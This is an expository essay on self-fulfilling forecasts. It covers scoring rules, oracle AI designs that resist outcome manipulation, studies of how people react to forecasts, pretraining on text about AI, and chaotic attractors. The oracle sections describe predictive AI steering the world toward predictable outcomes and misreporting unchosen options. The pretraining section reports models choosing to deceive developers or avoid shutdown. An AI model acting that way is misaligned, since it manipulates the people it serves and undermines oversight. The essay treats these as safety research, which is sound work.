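Suppose that publishing a forecast of 30 per cent for a disaster would make its probability 30 per cent, and publishing 98 per cent would make it 98 per cent. The first forecast has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the second of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. If forecasters are rewarded for low squared error, even one who has promised to publish only honest forecasts gains more by publishing 98 per cent and making the disaster almost certain.

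Strictly proper scoring rules always favour forecasts at the extremes. If the honest forecasts for a yes-or-no event are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, no such rule makes 60 the best of them. Oesterheld and colleagues use these numbers in an example where a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and the chance of a run after it publishes forecast p is R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Under squared error, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both have an expected loss of 0.09. A forecast of 100 per cent has the lowest expected loss, 0.054, although it makes the chance of a run 94.6 per cent.

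Much of this research concerns oracle AI, a proposed AI system that answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in the world. Its supporters hope it would be safer than an AI agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) adds that a system that maximizes its score could push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, and gives the extreme example that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

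Both honest forecasts of the disaster are accurate, so choosing between them requires a standard for judging outcomes. One option is to fine the forecaster 0.3 whenever the disaster happens. The scoring rule stays proper for forecasters without influence, because their reports do not affect the fine. The expected loss becomes 0.30 for the forecast of 30 per cent and about 0.31 for the forecast of 98 per cent, so the forecaster does slightly better by publishing the safer one. But whoever sets the fine has to put a number on how bad the disaster is, and the forecaster gains a direct reason to understate the risk if doing so makes the disaster less likely.

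*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the choice of which forecast to publish from the forecasting. A predictor estimates what would happen after each possible answer, and a separate program selects an answer by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If no answer would come true, the program can publish one that comes close. This division is reasonable because it makes the value judgement visible, but the program still relies on the predictor's estimates of harm.

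Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to letting the system choose its forecast at all, and proposes that it report a set of probabilities determined by a rule set in advance. The system reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of it, including the probability that would result if the system gave no answer.

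In Heitzig's example, forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent for a startup's success would each come true if published, and without a forecast its chance is 40 per cent. The smallest set lies between 10 and 40 per cent, so it leaves out 80 and 90. A variant that must include every forecast that would come true runs from 10 to 90 per cent. The founder can't learn from the first set that an optimistic forecast would also have come true, and the second is too wide to be much use. Either rule leaves the system no choice, but its designers must still choose between the rules, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

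### Keeping the forecast private

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster has no reason to exaggerate if its forecast doesn't affect the event. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, therefore think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence. Another proposal is to ask an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Heitzig objects that once someone has read the answer to this question, it no longer describes the world they are in. If an event has a 50 per cent chance without a forecast, and the reaction is the one in the first example, publishing a forecast of 50 per cent raises the chance to 55 per cent. The objection is decisive for a reader who wants to know what will happen. It matters less to a health ministry that wants to know how bad an epidemic would be if it did nothing, because the figure is useful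 even if the ministry then acts to prevent that outcome. But such a forecast is hard to check, because its accuracy can be seen only when nobody acts on it.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

A machine-learning model can also learn to make public forecasts without learning to exploit their effects. Training adjusts the model in small steps along the gradient, the direction that improves its score. A stop-gradient treats the true chance as a fixed number when calculating the gradient, even though the chance depends on the forecast.

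In the first example, the full calculation pushes the forecast upwards with a constant strength of 0.1 until it reaches 100 per cent. With a stop-gradient, the push is twice the gap between the true chance and the forecast, or 2(0.3 + 0.5p − p) = 0.6 − p. This raises forecasts below 60 per cent and lowers those above it, so training settles on 60 per cent, the honest forecast. Ordinary training often works this way, because it compares each forecast with the recorded outcome without calculating how a different forecast would have changed that outcome.

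Treutlein and Hudson show that training of this kind can settle only on fixed points, but no standard determines which one it reaches. In the bank-run example, a model whose forecast starts at 59 per cent ends at 10, and one that starts at 61 ends at 90. This is safer than a system that looks for the most predictable outcome, but the bank's survival still depends on where training happened to start.

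Engineers can also reintroduce the incentive to steer if they try many training methods and keep the one whose models score best after release, because this favours methods whose models influence events. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid rewarding or selecting a model for the effects of its forecasts, although they allow later training data to include outcomes observed after release as ordinary observations. They prove that training would then be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare among those with similar training errors and that training does not happen to favour them. They argue for these assumptions but do not test them on a real system.

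Markets can also weaken the incentive to influence the event. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market that publishes the average of its traders' forecasts and scores each trader separately. A trader whose forecast has little weight in the average gains little by trying to change the event's probability. If the reaction is the same as in the first example and traders are scored by squared error, two equally weighted traders would both report 70 per cent, making the true chance 65 per cent. Ten would each report 61.1 per cent, making the true chance 60.6 per cent.

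### Forecasts for each possible decision

If a forecast affects an event only through someone's decision, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each option. For example, the hospital could forecast readmissions with and without extra care. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this ensures that a correct forecast exists, but not that the forecaster has a reason to report it.

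In an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, treatment A succeeds half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time, and a doctor gives whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a squared error of 0.25, because the doctor chooses A. If the forecaster says that A succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the doctor chooses B, and the expected error falls to 0.1875. The forecast for B is correct, and nobody discovers the lie about A because no patient receives that treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot prevent misreporting in general, and that in some cases even the forecast for the chosen option will be false.

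One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how good the result is for the doctor. This removes the conflict, but it requires someone to put a value on every possible result. Another remedy is for the doctor to choose at random, giving every treatment some chance, and to give more weight to the scores of rarely chosen treatments. But then some patients will receive a treatment that the doctor believes is worse.

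Boeken and colleagues propose a third remedy, which is to charge the forecaster only for the first term of the squared error, (p − q)², and not for chance. The true chance q is unknown, but it can be estimated from repeated cases. If an event happens in a share s of n cases with the same forecast, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

If a forecaster says 100 per cent in 50 cases and the event happens in 40 of them, the penalty is 0.04 − 0.16/49, or about 0.037. The subtraction corrects for the difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency that arises by chance, so an honest forecaster's average penalty is zero. The forecaster is therefore no longer rewarded for making the event predictable, and has no reason to prefer a 98 per cent chance of disaster to a 30 per cent chance, or the reverse. This scoring rule can't be used for an event that happens only once,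 and a forecaster can still lie about the treatment that the doctor doesn't choose.

The options can be the numbers an organisation might publish. In the disaster example, an adviser could privately report that publishing 30 per cent would lead to a 30 per cent chance of disaster, and publishing 98 per cent to a 98 per cent chance. The organisation could then choose to publish 30 per cent. The list has to stay private, because the public might react differently to it than to a single number.

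### Competition between forecasters

In Hudson's scheme, each forecaster's reward is their own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable, because that raises everyone's score equally.

Suppose two forecasters both tell the doctor that treatment A succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the doctor relies on the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one of them switches to the honest figure of 50 per cent, the doctor chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and the other loses the same amount. Lying together is therefore not an equilibrium. A forecaster also doesn't gain by overstating B's success rate, because the doctor would then give B and the other forecaster's forecast would be more accurate.

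Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option and all the forecasters report honestly on it. The scoring rule does not have to specify which outcomes are good. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that score forecasters relative to one another in this way can guarantee this result. A forecaster may still be wrong about the rejected options without lowering its score, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among the acceptable options.

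Hudson tested competitive scoring in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the usual way, which included the full effect of their forecasts on the decision, became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the simulated user's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also reduced manipulation the model had already learned, faster than training it on events it could not influence.

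The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Real forecasters disagree, and if only one knows that a treatment works, the doctor may not be able to tell whom to believe. The options also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about individual dishes, so a forecaster can still influence which dish the professor orders by predicting that the professor will dislike the meal. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can narrow down a very long list of detailed options with a few comparisons.

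## How people and AI models respond to forecasts about themselves

Whether a public forecast can stay correct depends on how the predicted agents react to it, which can be learned only by observation. Researchers have studied how people react to forecasts of their movements and votes, and whether language models come to behave as their training text describes. The most useful studies compare agents who learned the forecast with similar agents who did not, because those who learned it might have acted the same way without it.

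### Cancelling a movement that a computer has predicted

The readiness potential is a slow change in electrical activity over the brain's motor areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* summarizes a 2016 study in which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used this signal in a game between a person and a computer. Ten participants each sat in front of a light with one foot near a button. They won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost a point for pressing it after the light turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random moments. The researchers then trained the computer on each person's brain recordings to turn the light red when it detected a coming movement.

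The red light was a forecast that participants could see, and the rules rewarded them for defying it. With random signals, they pressed the button before any red light in about two thirds of trials. With real predictions, they did so in only one third, pressed the button despite the red light in roughly another 20 per cent, and began to move but stopped in time in 15 per cent. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and they did not visibly move.

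If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the first muscle activity, participants almost never moved. If it turned red later, they could not avoid starting the movement, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. The limit probably varies from trial to trial. *Probing for Intentions* estimates it at about 130 milliseconds using a different method, which interrupts people with a signal shortly before they act.

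In 40 per cent of the trials with real predictions, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these private forecasts came more than 200 milliseconds before the person moved. When the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever moved, which suggests that they had cancelled movements they would otherwise have made. Some of the predictions might also have been false alarms, so the researchers looked for a second sign of preparation in the brain recordings, and found it more often than chance would explain in trials where nobody moved. People therefore probably did cancel movements in some of those trials, but the test cannot show how many.

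The experiment measures how quickly people can defy a forecast when the rules tell them to, not how often they would choose to. Until the last stage, participants did not know that the computer was predicting them, and treated the red light as an order to stop. When the researchers told them about the predictions and asked them to be unpredictable, they did no better at avoiding detection. A person whose foot is about to move may have too little time to defy the forecast, whereas the contrary box in the paradox of predictability has a minute to respond.

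### Win probabilities and turnout

A voter who hears an election forecast has days to react but cannot change the result alone, though the forecast may still affect whether they think voting is worthwhile. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning instead of their expected vote share. A small lead in votes can correspond to a very high chance of winning, so the same polls can make a race look close or almost decided, depending on which figure the forecast gives.

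In one study, 4,151 people read about an invented race for the US Senate. Those told that a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected, on average, a share of 56.5 per cent. Those told that the candidate had an 87 per cent chance of winning, the same projection expressed as a probability, expected an average share of 64.6 per cent. Some people evidently confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 per cent gave a vote share within one point of it.

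The researchers tested whether this affects behaviour by having 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Each player started with 15 dollars and joined one of two teams at random in each of five rounds. A player could pay one dollar to vote, which was supposed to raise the team's chance of winning. The player then gained two dollars if the team won or lost two if it did not. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast of the vote and a chance of winning, both set at random.

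A forecast that gave a candidate a 30 or 70 per cent chance of winning, rather than 50, lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points. A forecast of 10 or 90 per cent lowered it by 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). The researchers detected no effect of the forecast vote share, but there may still be one. The estimated effect per point was almost as large as for the chance of winning but much less precise, and the forecast shares stayed within ten points of a tie.

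A vote cost one dollar and winning was worth four dollars more than losing, so players who cared only about money would have voted only if their chance of deciding the result was above one in four. The real players' behaviour changed much more gradually with that chance. This matters because the fixed-point theorem of 1954 requires reactions without jumps.

A forecast can lower turnout and still be correct. Suppose 52 per cent of voters support candidate A, 48 per cent support B, and 60 per cent of each group would normally vote. If a confident forecast lowers turnout by 6.9 points in both groups, A still gets 52 per cent. If it lowers turnout only among A's supporters, A gets about 49 per cent and loses. In the game, players on the leading and trailing teams reacted alike. But Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the media that carried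 them had more liberal audiences. That is possible, but their evidence on the election itself is a correlation between expecting a clear result and not voting.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were out. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) asked people how close they expected the 2010 elections for US governors to be, before and after showing them different polls. Westwood and colleagues list it among the field experiments in which news of a close race did not change turnout. They add that some of these experiments used postcards, which people may not have read, and that telephone calls with similar news raised turnout among those who answered.

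### Joining the leader or helping the underdog

Voters can also respond to polls by changing sides. Herbert Simon's 1954 election model allowed for voters moving to either the leading side or the trailing one, but if these moves cancel out, they don't show up in a poll of the whole electorate. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, therefore followed individual voters. A month before the 2019 parliamentary election, they asked 1,007 Poles how they planned to vote, and just after it they asked them how they had voted.

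| First choice | Share of sample | Changed sides | Changed sides, as share of whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two leading parties | 64.1% | 14.4% | 9.2% |
| A trailing party | 35.9% | 22.1% | 7.9% |

Supporters of trailing parties were more likely to change sides, but there were fewer of them. The leading parties' combined share therefore fell by only 1.3 percentage points, although about 17 per cent of the sample had switched between leading and trailing parties.

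People who scored lower on a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to move to a leading party, perhaps because they took its popularity as a sign of quality. People who cared more about equal treatment were more likely to move to a trailing party. Both effects were small. A wish to belong to the majority, the usual explanation for moving to a leading party, predicted neither move.

Lammers and colleagues counted every change of sides, whether or not a poll had caused it. They then ran two simulated elections, with 202 Americans and 200 Europeans, in which they told people that either 90 or 10 per cent of other voters shared their choice. Supporters of the trailing candidate were more willing to switch if they imagined having forgotten a little about the election than if they imagined wanting both candidates to have a say. Supporters of the leading candidate showed the opposite pattern,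 though less clearly in Europe. These experiments support the two explanations, but people who imagine a motive may behave differently from people who have it.

Voters may not accurately report whether polls influenced them. *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) reports two surveys, with 1,001 participants in total, in which people underestimated a poll's effect on themselves when it had weakened their existing attitudes, but not when it had strengthened them.

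### Peruvians who voted a day late

Peru's election of April 2026 gave researchers a rare chance to compare real votes cast with and without a forecast. Ballots and other materials failed to reach 13 polling places in southern Lima on Sunday 12 April, so the 55,261 voters registered there had to vote on Monday. By then the polling firms Ipsos and Datum had published exit polls, and officials had released some of the count. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compares these polling places with 39 others nearby where people voted on Sunday and where voters were similar in past votes, age, education and other respects.

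The presidential election had a second round for the top two candidates. The exit polls agreed on who was first but not on who was second:

| Candidate | Datum | Ipsos | Effect of voting on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori | 16.5% | 16.6% | +0.8 |
| Rafael López Aliaga | 12.8% | 11.0% | +3.9 |
| Jorge Nieto | 11.6% | 10.7% | +11.2 |
| Ricardo Belmont | 10.5% | 11.8% | −2.8 |
| Roberto Sánchez | 10.0% | 12.1% | +1.2 |
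| Alfonso López Chau | 8.6% | 7.1% | −2.9 |
| Carlos Álvarez | 7.1% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| All others | 22.9% | 23.7% | −9.9 |

The effects are in percentage points of all registered electors. Blank and invalid votes fell by 2.9 points, and abstention rose by 5.8. The gains add up to a net shift of about 23 points.

Monday's voters moved mostly towards candidates who still had a chance of second place, which makes sense for voters who did not want to waste their vote. The gain for Fujimori, the leader, is too small to distinguish from zero, and the weakest candidates did not benefit. The polls cannot be the whole explanation, though. Belmont had about the same exit-poll figures as Nieto but lost support, possibly because of news reports about his health.

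Other things also changed overnight. Monday was a working day, and officials had announced that people at these polling places would not face the usual fine for abstaining, so different people may have turned out. Gallardo and colleagues also did not measure who had seen the exit polls. The study gives good evidence that voting a day later changed the result at these places, but weaker evidence of how much the forecasts contributed.

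### People who can settle a bet themselves

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price works as a public forecast. If a contract pays one dollar and costs 30 cents, the price implies a 30 per cent chance of the event. Some contracts are about events that one person can decide.

Near the end of an earnings call on 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he had been "tracking the prediction market about what Coinbase will say" (Coinbase, *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He then added the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3 to make sure they came up before the call ended. People had bet 84,000 dollars on these words on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

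Armstrong made a doubtful forecast certain for each of these words that nobody had yet said on the call. His motive is unusually clear because he explained what he was doing as he did it. But this is a single case, apparently a joke, and he reacted to the list of words, not necessarily to their prices.

A speaker who reacted to a prediction market for profit would decide what to say based on the price. If a contract that pays $1 when the speaker says a certain word costs 10 cents, the speaker can gain 90 cents by buying it and saying the word. If it costs 90 cents, the speaker can gain only 10 cents by doing the same, but about 90 cents by betting against the word and avoiding it. The closer the price is to zero or $1, the more a speaker can earn by proving the forecast wrong, so a prediction market can pay people to become contrary agents. Buying many contracts would move the price and reduce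 the gain.

Other recent scandals do not show that anyone changed a decision after seeing the odds. In April 2026, US regulators charged a service member with insider trading in contracts about the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the law firm Katten. An insider who bets on what they already know makes the market's forecast more accurate without changing the event. Fortune (2026) reports that gamblers sent death threats to a journalist covering an Iranian missile attack on Israel, and that some people fear officials might manipulate world events to win bets. The threats show that people with money at stake may pressure others.

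### Language models trained on text about AI

Companies train language models on text that includes fiction about hostile machines and research that warns of deception by AI systems. Some researchers worry that training on such text could lead models to behave as it describes. In 2025, the researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions.

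Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) carried out the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied only the training text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's.

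They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those in the scenarios drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
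|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The results support the hypothesis, but unevenly. Removing text about AI made the models choose the misaligned action less often on both sets of questions. Adding bad examples changed the results only on questions that resembled them. Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and the model with bad examples may have been close to guessing. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the examples did not cover.

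Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the kind of further training that companies use before release to make models follow instructions and avoid harm. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily if a model has already been trained on many examples of it. Warnings about AI therefore don't necessarily make finished models worse, and deleting them may not be the best remedy.

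Good examples also worked when the researchers added them only during the last 1 per cent of the initial training. Models trained on them scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower in tests of general ability. The main limitations are that the models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the results may be a poor guide to how a large model behaves when it carries out long tasks. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

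The most likely mechanism is imitation. A language model learns to continue text the way its training text would, and Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how the model predicts an "AI assistant" character will behave. If most AI systems in the training text behave well, a model that plays an AI system will probably do the same. It does not have to recognize the text as a forecast about itself or decide whether to fulfill it. This is more like a teacher's high expectations shaping a student than like Armstrong reading the market and choosing what to say.

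Researchers could test whether a fully trained model chooses how to react to a forecast by showing it a forecast of its next answer, giving it a reason to confirm or defy that forecast, and comparing its answers with those it gives without a forecast. If its answers changed according to the reason, imitation of the training text would be a much weaker explanation.

### What decides the reaction

People ignore many forecasts. In Poland, about 83 per cent of voters stayed with the group of parties they had first chosen, and in the voting game even a very one-sided forecast lowered turnout by only about 7 percentage points. The net shift of 23 points in Peru is larger, but it includes the effects of voting on a working day. All these figures except the Polish one are net changes, so they don't count people whose changes offset each other.

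Among those who do react, whether they follow or defy the forecast seems to depend mainly on what they gain. Participants in the duel defied the computer because the rules penalized them for confirming its forecast. Peruvian voters had a reason to leave candidates with no chance, but no similar reason to switch to Fujimori, who was already likely to reach the second round. Where people have little to gain either way, their knowledge and sense of fairness may matter more, as in Poland.

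How people react also depends on whether one person can change the outcome. Armstrong could decide whether a forecast about his own words came true, but a single voter has no such control over an election forecast and so reacts to what it implies about everyone else. This may be why there is clear defiance in the duel, where each forecast concerned one person's next movement, but not in the election studies.

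A forecaster cannot safely assume that the next electorate will react like the last one. Lammers and colleagues cite a study of Brazil's 2018 election in which people who voted after the first results came out moved towards the leaders. They also cite a study of Indian states in which trailing parties did better where the media could publish polls. If voters in different countries can react in opposite directions, a pollster who relies on an estimate from another election may correct a forecast in the wrong direction.

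Forecasters can sometimes measure the reaction directly by hiding some forecasts at random, as the researchers did in the duel. This is harder in an election, because voters who see a forecast tell others about it and the result depends on how many people have seen it.

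## Chaotic attractors: a predictable region and an unpredictable path

Even when nobody reacts to a forecast, a forecaster may be able to predict where something will end up but not how it will get there. In some physical systems, for example, the state is sure to lie in a known region after a while, but nobody can calculate where in the region it will be. Several writers on artificial intelligence have compared such systems to agents that pursue goals.

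### A pendulum that comes to rest

The state space of a system is the set of all the states it could be in. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, so each state is a point on a graph of speed against angle. As the pendulum swings, its state moves along a curve called a trajectory.

Friction makes the swings die down, so the trajectory spirals in towards the point where the pendulum hangs still. That point is an attractor, which is a set of states that a system approaches from all nearby starting points and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. For the pendulum, this is almost the whole state space. The exceptions are the states in which the pendulum is balanced exactly upright or has exactly enough energy to come to rest upright.

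Forecasting the pendulum's outcome requires no knowledge of how it started. Forecasting its path requires only a rough measurement of the start, because two pendulums that start almost alike usually swing almost alike.

Some systems have several attractors. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) describes a strongly damped pendulum driven by a regular force. It settles into rotating either clockwise or anticlockwise, and each rotation has its own basin. Near the boundary between the basins, a tiny difference in the pendulum's starting state can decide which way it ends up rotating, so even the outcome can be hard to predict.

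### The Lorenz system

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted a very simple system whose motion never repeats. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how fast the fluid circulates, y the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and z how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz used the constants 10, 28 and 8/3, which are now standard.

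The equations have three steady states. In one the fluid is still, and in the other two it circulates steadily in opposite directions, with x = y ≈ ±8.5 and z = 27. All three are unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the system away.

The system cannot go far, though. Let D be the distance from the state to the point (0, 0, 38). The equations imply that half the rate of change of D² is

962.7 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)²

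This is negative everywhere outside an ellipsoid, so D shrinks whenever the state is there. A sphere of radius 40 around (0, 0, 38) contains the whole ellipsoid. Every trajectory therefore eventually enters the sphere and never leaves.

Inside the sphere, the states settle onto an attractor that has no volume. If many copies of the system start from states that fill a small volume, that volume shrinks to about a millionth of its size in each unit of time. The attractor looks like two thin, spiral wings that join at the bottom. A trajectory on it circles one of the two states of steady circulation, moving gradually outwards, then crosses over and circles the other. It might make one, three or twenty loops before crossing back. An attractor with motion this irregular is called a chaotic or strange attractor.

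### How a small error grows

Lorenz discovered the reason for the irregularity by accident, in an earlier weather model with 12 variables. To repeat part of a simulation, he typed in numbers from a printout, which the computer had rounded to three decimal places. As Motter and Campbell recount, the new results matched the old ones at first. The differences then doubled about every four simulated days, and all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

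A simple rule in Lorenz's 1963 paper shows how this happens. Lorenz noticed that the highest value of z in one loop almost exactly determines the highest value in the next, and that the trajectory changes wings after any loop in which z exceeds about 38.5. If the maxima are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with ½ as the critical value, a maximum M is followed by roughly 2M if it is below ½ and roughly 2 − 2M if it is above ½. The table shows two trajectories whose first maxima differ by 0.001.

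| Loop | First trajectory | Second trajectory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.320 | 0.192 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.640 | 0.384 | 0.256 |

The two trajectories change wings at the same times up to loop 7. After loop 8 the first crosses to the other wing and the second does not, and from then on neither can be used to predict the other. They diverge even though nothing in the rule is random, an effect called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or the butterfly effect.

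The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such errors grow. While an error is small, its size after time t is on average about

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where δ₀ is its size at the start. A positive exponent means that errors grow exponentially. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) calculates the exponent for the Lorenz system by running two trajectories from almost the same state, repeatedly resetting the gap between them to a tiny size, and averaging its growth. The result is 0.906 per unit of time. An error therefore doubles about every 0.77 time units, which is close to the time the system takes to complete a loop.

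The system has three exponents, one for each dimension, which *Chaotic spin chains in AdS/CFT* (2022) gives as 0.905, 0 and −14.57. The positive exponent describes how neighbouring trajectories separate along the attractor. The zero exponent describes the direction of travel, because two nearby states on the same trajectory stay about the same distance apart on average. The negative exponent describes how quickly the system returns to the attractor after a disturbance. The region is predictable because errors that move the state off the attractor shrink, but small errors along the attractor grow and make the path unpredictable.

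### How far ahead a forecaster can see

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon, which Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, write as

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If the forecaster measures the starting state to within one millionth and can tolerate an error of 1, the horizon is ln(1,000,000)/0.906, or about 15 time units. The attractor is about 40 units across, so an error of 1 is still fairly small, but it grows to the size of the attractor within about four more time units.

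| Error at the start | Horizon in time units | Horizon in loops |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 7.6 | 10 |
| One millionth | 15.2 | 20 |
| One billionth | 22.9 | 30 |
| One trillionth | 30.5 | 41 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only about 8 time units to the forecast horizon. To double a horizon of 15 time units, the forecaster needs instruments a million times as precise. These figures are averages. Errors grow faster in some parts of the attractor than in others, so a particular forecast may fail earlier or later.

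Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere behaves like this, and every measurement of it contains some error, an acceptable weather forecast for a particular day in the distant future may be impossible.

### What stays predictable

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster still knows that the state will be on the attractor, most of which lies between −20 and 20 in x and y and between 0 and 40 in z.

Long-run averages are also predictable. Goluskin (2016), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, simulated the system for ten million time units, or more than 13 million loops, and found that z averaged about 23.55. When the attractor is ergodic (roughly, when almost every trajectory on it covers all its parts in the same proportions), those trajectories have the same average, so the forecaster does not need to know where the system started.

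Some facts about averages follow from the equations without simulation. Over a long time T, the average rate of change of z is (z(T) − z(0))/T, which approaches zero as T grows because z stays within fixed limits. The third equation gives the rate of change of z as xy − (8/3)z, so the average of xy must be 8/3 times the average of z, or about 62.8. Goluskin uses relations like this to prove limits that hold on every trajectory, for example that the average of z never exceeds 27.

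The share of time that the system spends in each part of the attractor is also fixed. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so a chaotic trajectory spends half its time with x above zero. Under Lorenz's simplified rule, the maxima spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run for almost every starting value. Half the visits to a wing then last one loop, a quarter last two and an eighth last three, as if a fair coin toss after each loop determined whether the system crossed over. The full equations give somewhat different proportions.

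Motter and Campbell explain that a property called shadowing makes it reasonable to trust a simulation for these averages. Rounding errors soon drive the simulated trajectory away from the true one with the same starting point, but it stays close for a long time to the true trajectory from a slightly different starting point, and that trajectory is just as typical of the system.

If someone asks whether x will be positive at time 100, the forecaster can give a 50 per cent chance. A long series of such forecasts will be calibrated, but they will not help predict any particular case.

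### Optimizing systems

The researcher Alex Flint has used attractors to define goal-seeking in general. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so despite disturbances. One example is a team of builders with a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it and still end up with the house in the blueprint. Flint observes that such systems are already known in dynamical systems theory as systems with attractors.

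Flint contrasts them with a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push, and with billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if anyone moves one of them while they are rolling. These examples show that chaos and attraction are separate properties:

| System | Is the path predictable for long? | Does it return after a small push? |
|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | Yes | Yes, to rest |
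| Satellite | Yes | No |
| Billiard balls | No | No |
| Lorenz system | No | Yes, to the attractor |
| Team of builders | No | Yes, to the finished house |

The last two rows match, and this match is the basis of the comparison between chaotic systems and agents.

The definition is so broad that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, although it does not choose anything. An optimizer in the narrower sense chooses its actions for their results. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, accepts that attractors count as optimization but regards agents as the more interesting kind. It adds that optimization has no generally accepted formal definition yet.

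### Kasparov's moves and Kasparov's win

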